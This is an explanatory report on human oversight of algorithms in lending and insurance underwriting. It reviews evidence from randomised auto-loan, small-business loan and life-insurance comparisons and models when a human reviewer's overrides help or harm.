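# Oversight of AI systems that outperform people in lending and insurance decisions

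## How lenders and insurers turn predictions into decisions

Underwriting means deciding whether to accept a borrower or an insured person, and at what price and on what terms. Loan officers and insurance underwriters once did this by reading an application and forming a judgement. Algorithms now do much of this work. An algorithm here is any formula or trained model that turns data about an applicant into a score, a recommendation or a decision. It can be a simple table of points or a machine-learning model, in which a computer works out the pattern from past cases. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, noted in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997) that the first models of the simpler kind had appeared more than fifty years earlier.

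Oversight of these systems often relies on a person who can review individual cases and change the result. When the algorithm is more accurate than that person, as it has been in several direct comparisons in lending, this arrangement needs a justification other than the person's better judgment.

### One loan application

When someone applies to a bank for a loan, the bank begins with her credit report. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which the American non-profit FinRegLab worked on with a group of large banks, lists the usual factors: whether she has paid on time, how much of her available credit she uses, how long she has had credit, what kinds she has, and how much new credit she has sought recently. All of this is hard information, meaning facts recorded as data. Soft information is knowledge that is difficult to record, such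 as a loan officer's impression that a shopkeeper's plan for a second shop is sensible. An algorithm can use soft information only if somebody finds a way to record it.

The next step is to score the applicant. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another American bank supervisor, describes the traditional method in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its manual for examiners of credit card lenders. The modeller collects past accounts, normally at least 1,000 that went well and 1,000 that went badly, where "badly" might mean a payment 90 days late. The modeller then uses statistical analysis to find the facts that best separate the two groups and to assign points to each possible answer. The applicant's score is the total of her points. Machine-learning models also produce scores, but they use more complicated patterns. In one of FinRegLab's examples, a recent missed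 payment on a card that the borrower rarely uses may signal much less risk than one on a card in frequent use.

A score by itself mostly ranks people. To turn it into a probability of default, the lender has to compare scores with what past borrowers actually did, a step known as calibration. Even then a probability is not a decision. Suppose the bank earns $300 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $2,700 on one that she does not. Lending to her pays, on average, if

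(1 − *p*) × 300 > *p* × 2,700

where *p* is her probability of default, which works out at *p* below 10%. A bank with cheaper funding or a stronger wish to grow would draw the line elsewhere and treat the same applicant differently on the same prediction. Managers choose the cut-off, and as the FDIC describes it they do so by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses.

In an example from FinRegLab, a lender approves everyone with a score of 700 or more, refuses everyone below 600, and looks further at those in between. Lenders can also use the score to set the price of a loan. In another FinRegLab example, a borrower with a score of 760 gets a mortgage at 6%, and one with 660 pays 6.7%. Lenders can also use the score to decide how much credit to offer, such as a $10,000 credit line for one customer and $1,000 for another.

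If our applicant scores 720, the bank may approve her by full automation, meaning that the algorithm's output takes effect without a person deciding the individual case. If she scores 650, her file may go to human review, in which a person examines the output and has the power to change it. When a reviewer departs from the algorithm's recommendation, the decision is called an override. One lender can use both arrangements, with reviewers seeing only applicants in the middle of the range, where the score is least decisive. A refusal or a worse price is called an adverse decision, a term that in insurance also covers a denied claim.

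Banks do not widely use generative AI (models that produce text or images) for underwriting, according to FinRegLab, because they are concerned that they could not manage the risks. The models they do use stay fixed between updates, so staff can check each new version before it goes live.

### Life insurance and claims

A life insurer starts in much the same way. The applicant answers questions about age, smoking and medical history, and the insurer may add prescription records or a blood test. An underwriter or an algorithm then places the applicant in a risk class, which determines the premium.

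Card lenders find out much sooner than life insurers whether a decision was right. The most common American credit scores rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments within 24 months. A life insurer may wait decades, and only a few in every thousand healthy people in early middle age die in any given year. This delay affects how much confidence to place in the algorithm. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2024) write in *Intelligent financial system* that AI's advantage over people lies in areas with fast feedback, digitised records and plenty of data. Life insurance has plenty of data, but its feedback is slow. An insurer that cannot wait might compare its algorithm's classifications with those its underwriters made in the past, but close agreement would show only that the algorithm can copy the underwriters, not that it is better.

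Mistakes are harder to undo in long-term life insurance than in credit card lending. A card issuer can cut a customer's credit limit when their score falls, but a life insurer that has underpriced a long policy with a fixed premium generally has to keep covering the customer at that price.

Claims handling is a different kind of decision because the customer has already paid, and the insurer has to establish whether the policy was in force, whether it covers what happened, and how much it owes. An algorithm may usefully predict which claims are fraudulent or how much a repair will cost, but the claimant's entitlement depends on the facts and the contract, and a probability does not settle either. A lender can see whether a borrower defaults, but no comparable event shows an insurer whether it decided a claim correctly. Judging a claims algorithm by the amount paid out would count every wrongful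 denial as a saving. Some wrongly denied claimants appeal or sue, but the insurer's records do not identify the rest.

### Three meanings of "better"

The claim that an algorithm is better than an underwriter could mean that it predicts more accurately who will default and who will repay. It could also mean that the algorithm makes better decisions for the firm, as measured by an outcome such as defaults, loan profit or insurance claims. Or it could mean that applicants, or the public, are better off. People often conflate these claims, but each requires different evidence.

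The oldest evidence is about prediction. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical formulas with expert judgement in a 1954 book. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) cites that book and later work for the finding that such formulas predict better than people. In 2018, Kleinberg and others argued that an algorithm could identify risky defendants better than judges did in American bail decisions. One reason formulas predict better, according to Lucia Reisch of Cambridge Judge Business School, is that they may be more consistent than people.

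There are exceptions, including a careful study that is also about bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a risk assessment in a random selection of cases. Judges' decisions differed from its recommendations in around 30% of cases when they had not seen the assessment, and in about a quarter when they had. The advice did not significantly improve the accuracy of their decisions. Following the recommendation every time would have tended to make decisions worse, in particular by imposing cash bail on more people who would have committed no crime if released without it. The instrument was simple, using nine factors on criminal history plus age, so the result is weak evidence about modern credit models, but it does show that an algorithm's superiority has to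 be established case by case.

Better predictions may not lead to better decisions, even by the firm's own measure. The firm may set the cut-off too high or too low, or staff may override good recommendations and follow bad ones. The firm may also have goals other than a low default rate. According to the FDIC, some card lenders use scores that rank applicants by the revenue they are expected to bring in over the first twelve months. A customer who carries a large balance at a high rate can be both riskier and more profitable than one who pays in full.

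Decisions that serve the firm may not serve the applicant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that a wrong approval mostly harms the lender, while a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. In a randomised trial of auto loans reported in *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), the machine's loans were more profitable and defaulted less often, but they also carried higher interest rates, so the lender's gains don't show whether borrowers gained too.

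### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

All three claims are hard to test because a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to her. Researchers call this gap in the data selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for the loan described above. Loan officers approve 600 of them, and 30 of those 600 (5%) default. The bank then runs a new algorithm on the same applications. It would also have approved 600 people, but not quite the same ones.

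| Group | Applicants | Defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and algorithm both approve | 500 | 15 |
| Officers approve, algorithm refuses | 100 | 15 |
| Officers refuse, algorithm approves | 100 | unknown |
| Both refuse | 300 | unknown |

The algorithm looks impressive on the cases with known outcomes. The 500 borrowers it would have kept defaulted at a rate of 3%, compared with 15% for the 100 it would have dropped. But it would also have lent to 100 people whom the officers turned away, and nobody knows how many of them would have defaulted. The algorithm's overall default rate would be 2.5% if none of them did and about 19% if all of them did. It beats the officers only if fewer than 15 of those 100 would have defaulted.

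The obvious remedy, assuming that the 100 rejected applicants would have behaved like accepted applicants with similar files, is unsafe because the officers may have relied on soft information that never reached the file. An applicant's employer may have been about to close, for example, or an applicant's story may have kept changing. If the 100 would have defaulted at 6%, like similar accepted applicants, the algorithm's overall default rate is 3.5% and it clearly outperforms the officers. But if their true rate was 20%, the algorithm's overall rate would be 5.8%, and the bank would have done better to keep its officers. An economist's article republished by the World Economic Forum (2014) argued that loan officers at one lender added value despite their biases, even with an automated model that had more than 700 data points on each borrower. Models have improved since then, but the statistical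 difficulty is the same.

Lenders have long known that their data don't show how rejected applicants would have repaid. Scorecard builders therefore include some of these applicants and make assumptions about how they would have performed, a procedure called reject inference. The FDIC says they rely on assumptions because lending to people the bank would otherwise refuse, just to improve the model, would cost too much and might do harm.

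The known part of the table also shows that the algorithm can be "better" in one sense but not in another. Of the 100 people whom the algorithm would have dropped, 85 repaid. Dropping all 100 would have left the bank $15,000 better off, at $2,700 for each default avoided and $300 for each good loan forgone, but it would have denied loans to those 85 people.

### What random assignment can settle

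Now suppose the bank splits 2,000 new applications at random. Officers decide one half and the algorithm decides the other. The two halves have about the same mix of good and bad risks, even in ways the files don't record. The bank no longer has to guess whether people whom only the algorithm would accept will repay, because it lends to those in the algorithm's half and tracks their repayments.

Random assignment also gives some information about refusals. Suppose the officers and the algorithm each approve 600 of their 1,000 applicants, and 570 of the officers' borrowers repay, compared with 576 of the algorithm's. Nobody knows how many of each 1,000 would have repaid, but the number should be about the same in both groups. So if the algorithm accepted six more good borrowers, it must have turned away about six fewer. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove a general version of this for trials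 in which people make every decision and chance determines whether they see the algorithm's advice. Such a trial identifies the difference in error rates with and without the advice, even though neither error rate is known.

That design is useful where law or caution requires a person to decide, but it can only give a range for how well the algorithm would perform alone. The range widens with the number of cases that people refused and the algorithm would have accepted. The table above has 100 such cases.

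None of these designs solves the whole problem. Applicants whom both sides refuse get no loan, so the bank cannot learn from the trial how many of them would have repaid. The method also assumes that an outcome depends on the decision and not on who made it. That is reasonable for a plain yes or no, but less so when the two sides charge different prices, since a borrower who can manage a loan at 8% may default at 14%. Randomising cases also does not correct a badly chosen outcome measure.

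### The oversight problem

With these distinctions in place, the trouble with putting a person in charge of a more accurate algorithm has three parts.

A reviewer may make the algorithm's decisions worse. An override helps only when the reviewer is right and the algorithm is wrong, so the reviewer's accuracy matters only in cases where the two disagree. A generally good underwriter can still make decisions worse in those cases, for instance through algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. But the reviewer may also have soft information that the algorithm lacks, and forbidding overrides would leave that information unused.

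The opposite failure is that the reviewer stops checking. If one recommendation in fifty is wrong, careful reading will find no errors in the other forty-nine, so a reviewer with a queue to clear has a strong incentive to read faster. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an algorithm's output without adequate checking, may further reduce scrutiny. The firm's records will still show that a person approved each decision, so the lapse is hard for outsiders to detect.

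The outcome measure also leaves out some harms. An algorithm can predict default very well while treating some group of applicants unfairly, and a claims algorithm can save money by denying people what their contracts promise. Rare failures are also easy to miss because past data may contain few or no examples of them. FinRegLab warns that a model's performance can deteriorate rapidly in an event such as a pandemic. An algorithm that did very well in ordinary years may be untested in such conditions, when a reviewer would be most useful.

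Telling reviewers to defer to the algorithm reduces harmful overrides but makes routine approval more likely, while telling them to be more active has the opposite effects. If the reviewer is there to protect fairness or contractual rights, the firm cannot judge her work by default rates or claims costs alone, because an override that gives a claimant what the policy promised will count as a loss in those figures.

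## Comparisons of algorithms with human underwriters

Lenders that replace their underwriters with an algorithm usually never learn how the underwriters would have handled the same applications. One large American auto lender did, because it kept its underwriters and randomly assigned each application to either them or the algorithm. Jansen and colleagues published the results in *Management Science* in 2025. This trial deserves more weight than the other comparisons in this section because random assignment made the two sets of applications alike.

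### The auto-loan trial

The lender works through car dealers and makes subprime loans, which are loans to people with weak credit. The dealer sends a buyer's credit application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. An underwriter therefore has to judge the borrower's risk and set a price that covers it without losing the auction.

Starting in 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application, with equal probability, to a human underwriter or a fully automated system. Jansen and colleagues report that about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships were assigned this way and led to roughly 140,000 loans.

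The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the money invested in them. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, a relative increase of 10.2%. Their default rate was 1.6 points lower than the underwriters' rate of about 23.5%, a relative decrease of 6.8%. The machine's loans also had annual interest rates 0.44 points higher, and when they defaulted, the lender recovered slightly more from selling the cars.

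The system was simple by current standards. As Jansen and colleagues describe it, the system put facts such as credit score and income into an equation, with weights that came from a regression, a standard statistical method for fitting a formula to past outcomes. The underwriters used the lender's written guidelines to sort borrowers into risk tiers and charged everyone in a tier the same rate. So the trial compared two ways of working, and some of the underwriters' disadvantage may have come from the lender's coarse guidelines.

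Most of the loans had not reached the end of their terms when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues had to estimate future defaults and recoveries for those still being repaid, using models they trained on more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans. These estimates could have hidden an advantage of the underwriters, since a model of recorded facts would miss any soft information behind their choices. But the machine still led by 2.5 points among the nearly 19,000 loans whose full terms fell within the data, so the estimates do not seem to explain its lead.

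A more serious limit is that the researchers could follow repayment only on loans the lender funded. They had no repayment outcome to study when the lender refused an application or a rival made a better bid, though they had some records of approved bids that lost the auction. Because of random assignment, the two sets of loans can still be compared fairly as a whole. But the trial gives no estimate of how many good borrowers each side turned away, because the two sides charged different prices and rival lenders also influenced who borrowed.

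Sasha Indarte of the Wharton School, who discussed the paper by Jansen and colleagues at a 2021 conference, wanted data on the rejected applicants for another reason. If the two groups of applicants looked alike before any decisions were made, readers could be more confident that the draw was random.

### Why the underwriters did worse

The machine's lead in profit over human underwriters was small for easy loans and large for difficult ones. Jansen and colleagues split borrowers into thirds by credit score and again by debt-to-income ratio, the share of income that goes to debt payments. The table gives the lead in percentage points.

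| Credit score | High debt-to-income | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.31 | 3.98 | 2.39 |
| Medium | 3.52 | 2.92 | 1.77 |
| High | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.64 |

The algorithm outperformed the human underwriters in every group, and its lead was largest among borrowers with low scores and heavy debts. Risky loans can be easy to judge, since an applicant may be an obvious bad risk, so Jansen and colleagues measured complexity separately, using a model's typical error in predicting default for loans with similar features. The algorithm's lead was also larger for more complex loans, even after they controlled for the likelihood of default.

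At this lender, people fell furthest behind the algorithm on the difficult cases. This counts against a common defence of human review, that the algorithm can handle routine cases while people take the difficult ones. Sending difficult cases to an underwriter would make sense only if she could add something beyond another reading of the same facts.

The other explanation is how the underwriters were paid. They received an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed. The per-contract payment rewarded them for winning auctions, and they could do this by offering loans just under one of the lender's thresholds. For high-risk borrowers, the lender restricted loans above 125% of the car's value ($25,000 on a $20,000 car). An underwriter who exceeded this threshold needed an exception and had to charge more, which made her less likely to win the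 loan, but she could still bid competitively just below it.

Jansen and colleagues found that human-underwritten loans clustered just below 125%, and that borrowers there were riskier than elsewhere, with more past bankruptcies. Among these loans, those underwritten by the machine were 8 points less likely to default within three years. Their profit was also 7.5 points higher, compared with a difference of 2.7 points across all loans.

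The trial does not show how underwriters with better incentives would have compared with the machine, so it is hard to say how much of the whole gap comes from pay and how much from the limits of human judgement. Indarte asked whether complex loans might be easier to manipulate, in which case the wider gap on those loans would also be partly an effect of pay. She also suggested testing whether the underwriters beat the machine at maximising their own earnings. If they did, the lender's first remedy might be a better pay scheme.

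The study also tested the machine and the human underwriters only separately. It had no group in which a person reviewed the machine's decisions, so it leaves open whether a reviewer would have improved or worsened the machine's results.

### What officers do with the same facts

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a lender where pay and pricing were less of a complication. Between 2011 and 2015, this Chinese firm made small, unsecured loans to businesses at about the same interest rate for every borrower. Its loan officers did not compete in auctions, and their bonuses depended on the revenue from their loans. Once they had approved an applicant, they mainly decided how much to lend. The average loan was about 55,000 yuan, or $8,000.

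The firm assigned applicants to officers at random, and every file held 70 recorded facts about the borrower and the business. Officers could then gather soft information by looking at photographs of the business or telephoning the borrower. The firm had no algorithm for rating borrowers, so Liu built one afterwards and asked how much better the lender could have done with the hard information it already held.

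Liu randomly split more than 30,000 loans into two parts and trained a model on one part to predict repayment. Liu then ranked the borrowers in the other part by the model's predictions within each month and reassigned the officers' loan sizes for that month in that order, with the largest loan going to the borrower the model rated safest. For example, if officers had lent 90,000 yuan to a risky shop, 50,000 to a safe one and 20,000 to one in between, the safe shop would get 90,000, the middle one 50,000 and the risky one 20,000. No borrower could receive more than the amount requested.

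Liu calculates that this reshuffle would have raised the lender's profit by at least 38%. The figure comes from a simulation, since nobody received the reassigned loans, and it depends on how the same borrower would have repaid a loan of a different size. Liu estimated this by comparing repayment among borrowers assigned to generous and strict officers. The assignment was random, so differences in repayment could be attributed to loan size. Errors in this estimate should mostly cancel out, because every increase for one borrower is matched by a cut for another. That holds only if repayment changes linearly with loan size, which Liu's data appear to support.

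Borrowers might also have refused smaller offers. Cutting an offer from 60,000 to 27,000 yuan raised the probability of refusal by 11.7%, an effect Liu considered modest and left out of the main calculation. Every borrower in the exercise had already been approved, so it avoids the problem of missing outcomes but does not show whom the lender should have approved.

The study is more informative than the auto trial about why officers fell short. Liu's model found 147 useful variables in the files, while individual officers used between 25 and 56 of them. A single recorded fact, such as the borrower's industry, can produce several variables. The officers mostly added facts up one by one, so they missed cases where one fact changes the meaning of another. For example, education matters more in some industries than in others.

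Officers also overreacted to alarming figures, such as a sudden fall in cash flow, by cutting borrowers' loans more than the risk justified. Such figures did indicate higher risk, since 28.1% of borrowers who defaulted had at least one, compared with 15.8% of those who did not.

The same officers were good at finding information beyond the recorded facts. To measure this, Liu trained a separate model to imitate each officer's use of the recorded facts, and treated the part of the officer's decision that the model didn't explain as soft information. That part must also contain some noise, such as the officer's mood that day, but it still predicted repayment. Moving from its lower quartile to its upper quartile was associated with a 1.5% higher profit rate. Alarming figures led officers to lend too little, but also to ask useful questions and gather more soft information. Liu improved on both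 the officers and the original model by training a model on the loans of the officers who were best at gathering soft information.

A loan officer's knowledge can be valuable even when her overall decisions are worse than the model's. A lender that wants to keep that knowledge might do better to have her collect and record it than reassess the whole file.

### Re-scoring past life insurance applicants

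Life insurance has one advantage over lending for this kind of comparison, which is that researchers can find out when a refused applicant died, whereas a refused borrower leaves no record of repayment. MassMutual, a large American life insurer, obtained death records even for applicants who never took out a policy. Maier, Carlotto and colleagues (2019), in *Transforming Underwriting in the Life Insurance Industry*, used these records to compare the firm's underwriters with its "life score", a number from 0 to 100 that ranks applicants of similar age, sex and smoking status by their risk of death.

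The simulation estimated what would have happened if the life score had assigned past applicants to risk classes. In one example, 100 non-smoking women aged 35 applied in 2005. Underwriters put 50 of them in the best class, 15 in the second and 30 in the standard class, and declined 5. The simulation ranked the same women by life score and put the top 50 in the best class, the next 15 in the second, and so on. Because the number of places in each class is fixed, the score can't outperform the underwriters just by being stricter and has to pick lower-risk applicants for those places.

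Maier and colleagues compared the applicants an algorithm's score would put in the best risk class with those underwriters put there, using about 650,000 applications from 2000 to 2014, among which there were 7,000 deaths. After 15 years, the group chosen by the score had 6% fewer deaths. Maier and colleagues describe this as a reduction in claims, but their simulation assumes that everyone kept their policy until death, and not all real customers do.

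The result depended on the type of model. The life score comes from a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees and can pick up combinations of risk factors. The team also tried a Cox model, the usual regression for survival data, but the applicants it placed in the best class had 8% more deaths than those the underwriters placed there. A regression beat staff at the auto lender but not at MassMutual, so a firm cannot assume that any reasonable model will outperform its own employees.

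The 6% warrants some caution. With 7,000 deaths across all classes, it amounts to a few hundred deaths at most. Maier and colleagues also tested the model on applicants held out of its training, but the training data covered the whole period, so a prediction for a 2003 applicant could draw on later deaths, which the underwriters could not have known about. The test favoured the underwriters in one respect, because they had prescription histories and driving records that the model lacked.

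The cases where the algorithm and the underwriters disagreed provide the most useful evidence for oversight. The table shows death rates for non-smokers, adjusted for age, sex and similar factors, with the average for the underwriters' best class set to 100.

| Model's class | Underwriters: best | Underwriters: second | Underwriters: standard | Underwriters: below standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
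| Best | 84 | 85 | 109 | 177 |
| Second | 100 | 120 | 143 | 256 |
| Standard | 126 | 143 | 174 | 247 |
| Below standard | 226 | 306 | 340 | 653 |

When the disagreement was small, the model predicted mortality better than the underwriters did. People whom the model put in the best class and the underwriters put in the second had a mortality rate of 85, while those whom the underwriters put in the best class and the model put in the second had a rate of 100. Large disagreements, however, were associated with higher mortality whichever of the two gave the worse rating. Applicants whom the model rated best and the underwriters rated below standard died at a rate of 177, more than twice that of the people on whom both agreed. The underwriters must have known something about these applicants that the score did not reflect.

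In the system that Maier and colleagues describe, MassMutual limits the score with thousands of automated rules. A very high body mass index, for example, disqualifies an applicant from a preferred class whatever the score. Underwriters review the cases that trigger a rule and can override it. The simulation tested only the score, so its 6% does not measure the combined system's performance.

*Improving the Accuracy and Transparency of Underwriting with AI*, a later paper on the score, reports a reduction of 9% rather than 6%. It is unclear how much of the increase is a real improvement. Maier and colleagues were already retraining the model about twice a year and adding newly recorded deaths, so the model and the test data could both have changed. People who built the score wrote both papers, and five MassMutual employees wrote the first. That does not make the figures wrong, but an outsider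 could check them only with the insurer's records.

### Letting software approve riskier mortgages

Another kind of evidence comes from changes in the rules about which cases software may decide. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures American mortgages, many of them for people with weaker credit. Until 2016, the FHA required a human underwriter to review any application with a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43%. It then allowed software to approve such loans. If human review had been screening out risky borrowers, defaults should have risen after it became optional.

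Research on high-risk borrowers suggests that automation widened access to credit without raising credit risk. Khoei, an economist at the University of Kentucky, cites Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) as finding that automated underwriting extended credit to these borrowers without making default more likely. Rahman (2024), in *Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality*, studied the removal of a restriction in a major automated mortgage system. The restriction had limited the use of the system's algorithm for some applicants because poorer data had made its risk assessments inaccurate. Rahman compared changes for the affected applicants with changes for others over the same period. Lifting the restriction gave more people mortgages, with no noticeable effect on credit risk, and accounted for 26% of the increase in approval rates.

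These findings are directly relevant to oversight because they concern the removal of a barrier to automated approval, but they are less direct evidence that software judges better than people. Approvals may have risen without added risk because underwriters had been refusing good borrowers, or because lenders had avoided applications that took an underwriter's time. Rising American house prices in the years after 2016 may also have kept some poor lending decisions from causing losses, since homeowners in trouble could often sell rather than default.

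### Unusual conditions

The three direct comparisons all use applications from before the Covid-19 pandemic. The auto lender's records stop in July 2019, the Chinese loans date from 2011 to 2015, and the latest MassMutual applications are from 2014. They therefore compare algorithms with people in fairly ordinary years, when a model trained on the past should do best.

A credit model can fail in a crisis even if all its data are correct. In March 2020, a waiter and a nurse might have had the same credit score, income and debts. A model trained on earlier years would have treated them much alike if occupation had mattered little in those years. A loan officer who had heard that restaurants were closing would have considered the waiter riskier. She might also have overreacted and refused every waiter, including those with savings or a new job. People can use news that has not yet reached the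 data, but they will not necessarily do better than the algorithm in a crisis, because their experience also comes from ordinary years.

Defaults may appear too late for lenders to rely on them to detect problems. In the auto lender's data, the monthly risk of default kept rising until about 24 months after a loan began. For loans just under the 125% limit, Jansen and colleagues found that the gap between human and machine default rates was almost the same as usual after 12 months. It had shifted 4.3 points in the machine's favor by 24 months and 8 points by 36 months. A lender that checked only first-year defaults would have missed one of the largest differences in the trial. If a shock made the machine worse than the human underwriters, the lender might make bad loans for a year or more before the problem appeared in its default figures.

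An average over ordinary years can also be misleading about whether to keep human review. Suppose full automation earns a lender $100 more per loan than its staff would in each of nineteen quarters, then $2,500 less per loan in the twentieth. With equal lending in each quarter, the lender would have been better off with its staff, but a trial that ended after the nineteenth quarter would have shown the algorithm ahead throughout. These numbers are invented, and real losses in a crisis could be much smaller. A lender might keep full automation in normal times and plan in advance who can tighten limits or stop automatic approvals when conditions change. Someone would then need to watch the whole portfolio and the economy, which is a different job from reviewing individual applications.

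### Where superiority has not been shown

The auto trial does not show that borrowers were better off. On an $18,000 loan over six years at about 19% interest, an extra 0.44 percentage points costs the borrower around $4.50 a month, or $330 in total. But some people avoided loans they could not have repaid, which may have been worth far more to them. Nobody can work out the net effect without knowing what happened to the applicants the lender refused.

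The results also come from models that turn recorded facts into a score. A language model that reads bank statements and drafts a recommendation can make other kinds of errors, such as misreading a document or stating an income that appears nowhere in the file. A regression's success with auto loans is weak evidence of how often those errors would occur. A firm that wanted to use such a system would need to compare it with its own underwriters on the same kinds of application and track the outcomes.

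Claims handling has no ready measure of accuracy, because a model can predict the cost of a claim very well without determining whether the policy covers it.

Suppose 100 people each claim $10,000, and the policy covers 80 of the claims. Staff pay 78 of the valid claims and 4 of the invalid ones, while an algorithm pays 70 valid claims and 2 invalid ones. Judged by the contract, the staff make 6 mistakes and the algorithm makes 12. The algorithm still looks clearly better on a measure of claims costs, because the insurer pays out $100,000 less, but $80,000 of that saving is money the insurer owed.

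The insurer could not make this comparison from its ordinary records. A model trained on its past decisions would also learn to repeat any wrongful denials among them.

A fair test would need a separate judgement of what each claim was worth. An insurer could draw a random sample of claims, including those it had denied, and give the full files to independent experts who did not know what the staff or the algorithm had decided. The experts would sometimes need to ask for evidence that nobody had collected. They would also disagree about some cases, such as whether a treatment was medically necessary, and how often they disagreed would limit how precisely the insurer could measure the accuracy of staff or software. The insurer would need to count wrongful denials separately from overpayments, because a single error rate would give a family's loss of cover the same weight as a small overpayment.

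## Economic models of reviewing an accurate algorithm

The auto-loan trial did not establish whether human review would have improved the machine's results, but simple arithmetic shows what that would have depended on.

### When overrides help

Suppose an algorithm gets a share *p* of its decisions wrong, where a wrong decision is one that the firm would reverse if it knew the outcome. A reviewer examines every case. She corrects a share *c* of the algorithm's errors, but she also reverses a share *f* of its correct decisions. Review removes *pc* errors per case and adds (1 − *p*)*f*, so it reduces the total only if

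*p* > *f* / (*f* + *c*)

A hypothetical reviewer corrects 40% of the algorithm's errors and reverses 4% of its correct decisions, so she is ten times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one. The table shows her effect on 10,000 cases.

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 320 | 1,520 |
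| 5% | 500 | 200 | 380 | 680 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 396 | 456 |

She removes a net 480 errors when the algorithm is wrong 20% of the time and adds a net 180 when it is wrong 5% of the time. The break-even error rate is about 9.1%. Her skill is the same in every row, but as the algorithm improves, she sees fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions that she could wrongly reverse. To improve on an algorithm with a 1% error rate while still catching 40% of its errors, she would have to reverse fewer than about one in 250 correct decisions.

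If all errors are equally bad, review helps when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are right. That share is 71% in the first row and 34% in the second, so review helps only in the first. A lender can't calculate the share directly from its records, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

The formula applies only to the cases the reviewer sees, so a firm can do better by choosing which cases to send her. Suppose the 5% error rate is an average of 32% in 1,000 unusual cases and 2% in the other 9,000. Reviewing only the unusual cases removes a net 101 errors, whereas reviewing everything adds 180. This assumes that the firm can tell which cases are unusual and that the reviewer is as good on them as on the rest. In the auto trial, the underwriters performed worst relative to the machine on complex loans, which is some reason to doubt the second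 assumption.

### Rare but costly errors

Counting errors gives a bad loan the same weight as a lost customer. In the loan example used earlier, a default costs the bank $2,700 and a good loan earns it $300. Suppose the same reviewer sees 10,000 loans that the algorithm has approved, of which 5% will default. She stops 200 defaults, saving $540,000, and turns away 380 good borrowers, forgoing $114,000. The bank gains $426,000 even though she adds more errors than she corrects, so it could pay up to $42.60 a file for review. Measured in dollars instead of errors, the break-even default rate drops from 9.1% to 1.1%.

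However, this reviewer is very good. 34% of the applicants she turns away would have defaulted, compared with 5% of all those she sees. Probably few underwriters could do that using only the facts the algorithm has already considered. The bank's gain also does not count what the 380 refused borrowers lost.

Suppose a health insurer's algorithm decides 10,000 claims. It makes 100 ordinary errors that cost $500 each and five that cost $200,000 each, perhaps because the insurer wrongly denies an urgent treatment and the patient sues. Reversing a correct decision costs $500. If the reviewer again catches 40% of errors and reverses 4% of correct decisions, she saves $20,000 on the ordinary errors and $400,000 on the costly ones, but loses $198,000 by reversing correct decisions. Review is worth $222,000 before her pay. Without the five costly errors, review would lose $178,000.

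Review is therefore worthwhile for the insurer only if she catches more than about 18% of those five errors on average. Because there are only five in 10,000 claims, the insurer would need a great deal of data to measure her success rate. The MassMutual comparison offers some reason to hope that people notice serious problems, because applicants whom the score rated best but the underwriters rated below standard had high death rates. But those underwriters had assessed each applicant themselves, and a reviewer who expects the algorithm to be right may read less carefully.

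### Paying someone to look for errors

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School model a reviewer whose success rate depends on her effort, which her employer cannot observe. When the algorithm is rarely wrong, paying her for good results gives her little reason to read carefully. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters measured this kind of loss of effort. The price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better", Cachon says in the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*.

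Bastani and Cachon use the term "human-AI contracting paradox" for a situation in which a person and an algorithm might do best together, but the firm may rationally avoid combining them because it costs too much to keep the person alert. According to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the firm might delay adopting the algorithm, or let it run alone and accept occasional failures. It might even prefer a less reliable algorithm because people monitor it more closely. The summary also suggests that firms gain more from an algorithm with predictable weaknesses than from one that is equally reliable in all cases, because reviewers then know where to look.

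*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. In its model, the reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1 and catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). She never reverses a correct decision, so *f* is zero, review always improves accuracy, and the only problem is how much it costs.

Suppose that *q*(*e*) = *e*, that effort costs her *e*²/2 dollars per case, and that the firm pays her *R* dollars for each correct final decision. The final decision is correct unless the algorithm errs and she misses it, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *e*). She therefore chooses *e* to maximise

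*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

and the answer is *e* = *Rp*. To get an effort of 0.5, the firm must set *R* at $5 when *p* is 10% and at $50 when *p* is 1%.

Most of this money rewards the reviewer for the algorithm's accuracy. At *p* = 1%, she would earn an average of $49.50 a case for doing nothing and $49.75 for an effort of 0.5. The extra 25 cents is enough to motivate her because the effort costs her only 12.5 cents, but the firm pays the full $49.75. She also prevents only one error in every 200 cases, down from one in 20, so the firm's cost per prevented error rises from $95 to $9,950.

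Yin and colleagues prove that if a risk-neutral reviewer's pay rises linearly with accuracy, expected pay must be at least *C*/*p* to sustain a given effort, where *p* is the algorithm's error rate and *C* is a constant that depends on the effort. The required pay therefore rises as the algorithm becomes more accurate. Checking a random sample of ordinary cases does not help, because errors are as rare in the sample as in the other cases.

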